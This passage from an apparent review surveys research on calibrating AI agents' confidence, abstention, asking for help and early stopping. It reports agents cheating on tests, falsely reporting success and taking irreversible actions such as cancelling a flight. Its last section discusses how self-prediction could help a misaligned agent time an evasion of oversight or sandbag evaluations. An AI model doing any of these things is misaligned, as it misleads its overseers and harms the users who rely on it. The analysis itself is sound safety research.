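Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message.

They then trained search agents with RLCR's reward, which improved calibration but lowered accuracy. For the smallest model, ECE on the factual questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The $p^2$ formula may explain the drop in accuracy. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 to an ordinary correctness reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's, so an agent that usually fails gains little reward by trying harder.

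The proposed remedy gives a correct answer a reward of $1+\beta_1[1-(1-c)^2]$ and a wrong one $-\beta_2c^2$. A correct answer now gets at least 1, however low the stated confidence $c$, and a wrong one never gets more than 0. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the rule is still proper and is equivalent to RLCR with less weight on the Brier score. If they differ, the confidence that maximizes expected reward is no longer the true probability of being correct.

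With this reward, accuracy recovered and calibration still improved. On a set of unfamiliar factual questions, the smallest model's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. The improvement in calibration also held when live web search replaced a stored copy of Wikipedia. On competition maths with code, ECE fell but stayed above 0.5.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, reran both rewards with search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B and got a different result. The averages are over eight question sets:

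| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| The same, rescaled afterwards | 37.0% | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| RLCR | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 |
| Reward of Xuan and colleagues | 33.5% | 0.300 | 0.647 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 |

Here the model trained with RLCR kept its accuracy, while the one trained with the reward designed to protect accuracy lost some. The drop in accuracy that Xuan and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the model and training settings. Rescaling gave the lowest ECE but ranked the answers barely better than guessing.

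In DualStake, the agent states its confidence after each search and again after the answer. In all four models tested without calibration training, confidence after the last search, before the agent had written its answer, was better calibrated than confidence in the answer. The reward treats confidence as a bet, with stakes from 0.1 to 0.9, which the agent wins if the answer is good and loses if it is bad. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because the agent does best by betting the maximum whenever a good answer is more likely than a bad one. DualStake still did well, which suggests that ranking can improve without a proper rule.

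### Repeating the experiments on other models

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, reran RLCR and four other methods on Qwen3-8B. With RLCR, ECE on maths fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82. On kinds of question the model hadn't trained on, ECE fell only from 0.47 to 0.31, and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. The method in which the model states its confidence before answering ranked answers almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.81 on maths and 0.67 on the other questions.

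After training, the model still expressed its confidence with only a few high figures. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, and before training, fewer than 5% of its confidence figures were below 50%. If a model writes "20%" once in a thousand attempts, training has almost no chance to reward that figure when it is right.

Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore first taught the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sampled 50 answers per question and replaced each answer's stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and either 100% if that answer was correct or 0% if it was wrong. For a question with a 40% success rate, correct answers were therefore assigned 70% confidence and wrong ones 20%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. After this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell further, to 0.09 on maths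 and 0.18 on other questions.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. Over 437 training steps with a reward like RLCR's, the average confidence of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned the method only lightly, so it might still work on that model, but the failure shows that calibration doesn't come automatically.

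Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that scoring each answer alone pushes confidence towards 0 and 1, which leaves too little difference between high-confidence answers. In theory, a proper scoring rule also rewards intermediate confidence levels, but their results suggest that training often doesn't produce them.

Their method pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the lowest cut-off at which the accepted answers, those above it, stay within a chosen error rate. It then rewards correct answers for being above the cut-off and wrong answers for being below it. With errors among accepted answers held to 5%, a model could answer 0.8% of maths questions when trained with RLCR and 42.4% when trained with their method. When the model was trained on HotpotQA and tested on unfamiliar datasets, the shares were 12.3%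 with RLCR and 23.6% with their method.

### What training teaches about unfamiliar tasks

Calibration was often worse on unfamiliar questions, although Xuan and colleagues' search agents were better calibrated on these than on familiar ones. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer a possible explanation for the weaker results. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. As in MAGELLAN, a small added network made the prediction, rather than the model stating it in words. The researchers knew the exact probability the model gave each option, so they could compare the prediction with both the probability of the correct option and how strongly the model favoured any one option.

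After training, the models' predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with their true accuracy on topics absent from training, compared with 0.04 for their stated confidence before training. But the predictions followed different signals on different questions. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics, which were further from the training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with how strongly the model favoured one option.

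The difference is largest when a model reliably chooses the same wrong option. The model's true accuracy is then near zero, but the trained predictor often forecast a high chance of success. On four-option questions, it never forecast less than 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

An entropy score measures how strongly a model favours one option, and calculating it requires no outcomes. So on unfamiliar topics, a predictor trained on outcomes behaved much like an open-loop measure and likewise failed to detect confident errors. Yax and colleagues studied small models that answered without reasoning, and agents on long tasks may differ. Hathidara trained and tested a separate agent in each environment, so those experiments can't show whether confidence learned in a household game would still be useful in an online store.

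## When is a success forecast good enough to act on?

A forecast is good enough if it leads to the right decision, and that depends on what success and failure are worth. Suppose an agent gains $G$ if it succeeds, loses $L$ if it fails, and gets nothing if it declines. If its true chance of success is $p$, the average result of an attempt is

$$pG-(1-p)L=p(G+L)-L$$

This is positive only when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

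With equal stakes, as in the dollar contracts, the threshold is 0.5. If a success earns 1 and a failure loses 9, the threshold is 0.9.

If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 9, attempting a task is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 0.9, so a forecast error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of that threshold. An agent that forecasts 0.95 for every task but succeeds 35% of the time expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 per attempt, but its true average is 0.35 − 0.65 × 9 = −5.5. Over 100 tasks, it expects to gain 50 and instead loses 550. If it had forecast 0.6, it would still have been 0.25 too high, but it would have declined every task and lost nothing.

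The threshold is higher for an agent that can ask for help. Suppose a person can always complete the task, but asking reduces the gain from $G$ to $G-c$, where $c$ is smaller than $G$. The agent should then work alone only if $p>1-c/(G+L)$. If $c=0.5$ in the example, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

Choosing the best few of many tasks is easier because only the ranking matters, as when picking the best of several runs. But a ranking doesn't show whether the chosen tasks are worth attempting. Suppose a team attempts the 10 tasks with the highest forecasts out of 100, and each has a 60% chance of success. If the team gains 1 from each success and loses 9 from each failure, it loses an average of 3 per task.

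### Telling a model the threshold

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers, so $L$ and the threshold are both 0 and a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, mark answers only as right or wrong. They propose stating a threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake, which is 9 points when $t$ is 0.9.

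*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train one model to follow any stated threshold failed. The training used GRPO, which divides the differences between rewards by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group's answers are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong ones always end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1, so it makes no difference whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. He and colleagues left out the division and, to keep training stable, gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds.

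When the researchers raised the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold. If a correct answer gained 1 point and a wrong answer lost 9, the model would lose about 0.9 points per answer. A 30-billion-parameter model almost always met its targets when the researchers pooled all the questions, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions, it fell short by an average of 37 percentage points.

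### Setting a threshold from past results

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past results to choose a cut-off with a stated error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should consult a person. A language model lists four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

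To set the cut-off, the researchers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. Suppose they want the correct option to meet the cut-off in at least 85% of new situations. They sort the 400 probabilities that the model gave to the correct options from highest to lowest, and use the 341st as the cut-off (0.85 × 401, rounded up). In a new situation, the robot keeps every option at or above this value. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. For example, with a cut-off of 0.2, the robot asks when the two bowls have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, but acts when they have 0.9 and 0.05.

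The method works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but poor ones make the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain option letters regardless of the options' content, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

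Even with better probabilities, the robot may ask for help very often. In a food-sorting task with several steps, it succeeded 74% of the time against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by fine-tuning the language model so that fewer options pass the cut-off. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In a kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

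The error rate also covers all situations, including those where a person helped. Suppose the robot acts alone in 20 situations out of 100. A success target of 85% allows 15 failures, and all 15 could occur in those 20. An agent deciding whether to attempt a task needs a limit on failures among the tasks it accepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls something closer to this for single answers.

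A strict limit on failures among accepted tasks can force an agent to decline most of its work. If 35 of 100 tasks would succeed and at least 90% of accepted tasks must succeed, the agent can accept no more than 38, even if it ranks every success above every failure. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum abstention rate for structured outputs, such as data in a fixed format.

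All these guarantees assume that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. A new tool, a new prompt or a different group of customers can break this assumption. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) addresses this problem for robots planning their movements. They combine a generative model with a more cautious form of conformal prediction that allows for the model's errors, and report that the robots behaved safely in a simulator under several kinds of change. Nobody has shown that this approach works for an agent whose tasks arrive as free text.

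### Declining impossible tasks

An agent should decline any task that it has no chance of completing, whatever the stakes. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. In a sample checked by hand, 95% were impossible. Agents had to judge each task before starting and stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 still attempted 23.5% of the tasks, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempted 73.9%. Failed attempts used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early.

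When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the best pair continued with only 2.6% of the "impossible" tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing a plan first makes the missing tool easier to notice. But an agent that always stopped would score 0%, so these rates don't measure how much useful work an agent would refuse. It is also unclear how many of the continued tasks were real failures, because for all nine models the reported number of "impossible" tasks completed correctly equals the number continued.

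*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflicting record, so the agent should complete one and decline or ask about the other. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. In 97 pairs, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools, so a forecast made from the instructions alone could not have caught it.

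Timing caused some of the worst failures. In one case, agents cancelled a customer's flight, then found no suitable replacement and reported that the rebooking had failed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that invented buttons, skipped steps or reported success too early, although they could see that the task was impossible and had the option to report it.

Letting agents stop and flag a task for a person can reduce cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents had the option to flag the task, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks by a relatively small amount.

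### Quitting risky tasks

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky requests with missing details. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With ordinary instructions, the agent sent the money to the first address. When the instructions allowed it to quit, it recognised the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. When the instructions listed the situations in which it had to quit, it stopped and asked.

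On a scale from 0 to 3, the detailed instructions raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled while its helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4o quit 58%, and its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

The drawbacks of quitting were probably smaller in this experiment than they would be in ordinary work. Every request was risky and incomplete, and a language model assigned the scores. An agent that quit 72% of routine requests would be nearly useless. The experiment supports quitting when details are missing and the stakes are high, but it doesn't measure how often the same instructions would stop an agent unnecessarily.

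### Stopping a failing run early

An agent can also start a task and stop when failure looks likely. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) replayed recorded runs and, at each turn, asked the model to estimate how much more of the budget it would need or declare the task impossible. The models detected failure late. On runs that failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping when the model declared a task impossible would have saved many tokens.

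Other systems use a separate monitor trained on past results. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reads an agent's activations from the first round of interaction and lets the user choose what share of successful runs to keep. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses a small language model to read the recent thoughts and actions of an agent working on software issues.

| Method | Tokens saved | Cost in successful work |
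|---|---|---|
| Lin, Wang and colleagues | 28–64% on failed runs | 1.6–4.2 points of success rate |
| *Doomed from the Start*, best result | 60% | 10% of successful runs (target) |
| *Doomed from the Start*, stricter setting | 45% | 5% of successful runs (target) |
| *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* | 15–20% | About 5% of successful runs |

Losing some successes to save tokens is worthwhile if the agent has more tasks to spend those tokens on. Suppose it normally completes 60 tasks out of 100. If it loses 5% of these but uses 20% fewer tokens, it completes 57, which is about 19% more tasks per token. This is still a loss if each of the 100 tasks matters. Simple rules also save tokens. For one model, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* saved 20.4% of tokens, while a rule based only on the length of the run saved 11.4%.

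### Asking for clarification

If an agent forecasts a low chance of success because a request is incomplete, asking the user a question may be better than refusing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's 50%. By then, an agent may have done work that the answer makes useless.

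An agent that questions every clear request wastes the user's time, so it also needs to recognize when to proceed without asking. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when something is missing. Its agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and made the right choice between asking and proceeding on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they chose correctly.

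The user also needs to be able to answer the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about incomplete software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

### Is better self-prediction safer?

Better self-prediction helps a well-intentioned agent avoid harm. An agent that knows it has a 35% chance of handling a bank transfer correctly can leave the transfer to a person. But if it mistakenly believes the chance is 95%, it will go ahead even when instructed to be careful, because its estimate makes going ahead seem careful.

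The same ability could help an agent with harmful aims. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict failure is more useful to an attacker. A misaligned agent, which pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, faces a similar choice when it considers evading human oversight. Its loss $L$ comes from being detected, and if $L$ is large, it should act only when it is almost certain to succeed. An overconfident agent would act too soon and give its developers a better chance of noticing.

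Self-prediction also matters for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To hit a target score, the model has to predict which questions it can answer correctly. If it is overconfident, it will score below the target. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss by enough for testers to notice, but they warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

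Overconfidence is a poor safeguard, both because it causes accidents in ordinary work and because a record of past results can correct much of it. Developers can limit the risk from a misaligned agent by keeping the forecast in a separate monitor, as *Doomed from the Start* and *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* do, so that they can stop or decline tasks without training the agent to predict its own success. This doesn't prevent misuse, since someone who runs an agent for harmful purposes can use such a monitor too.
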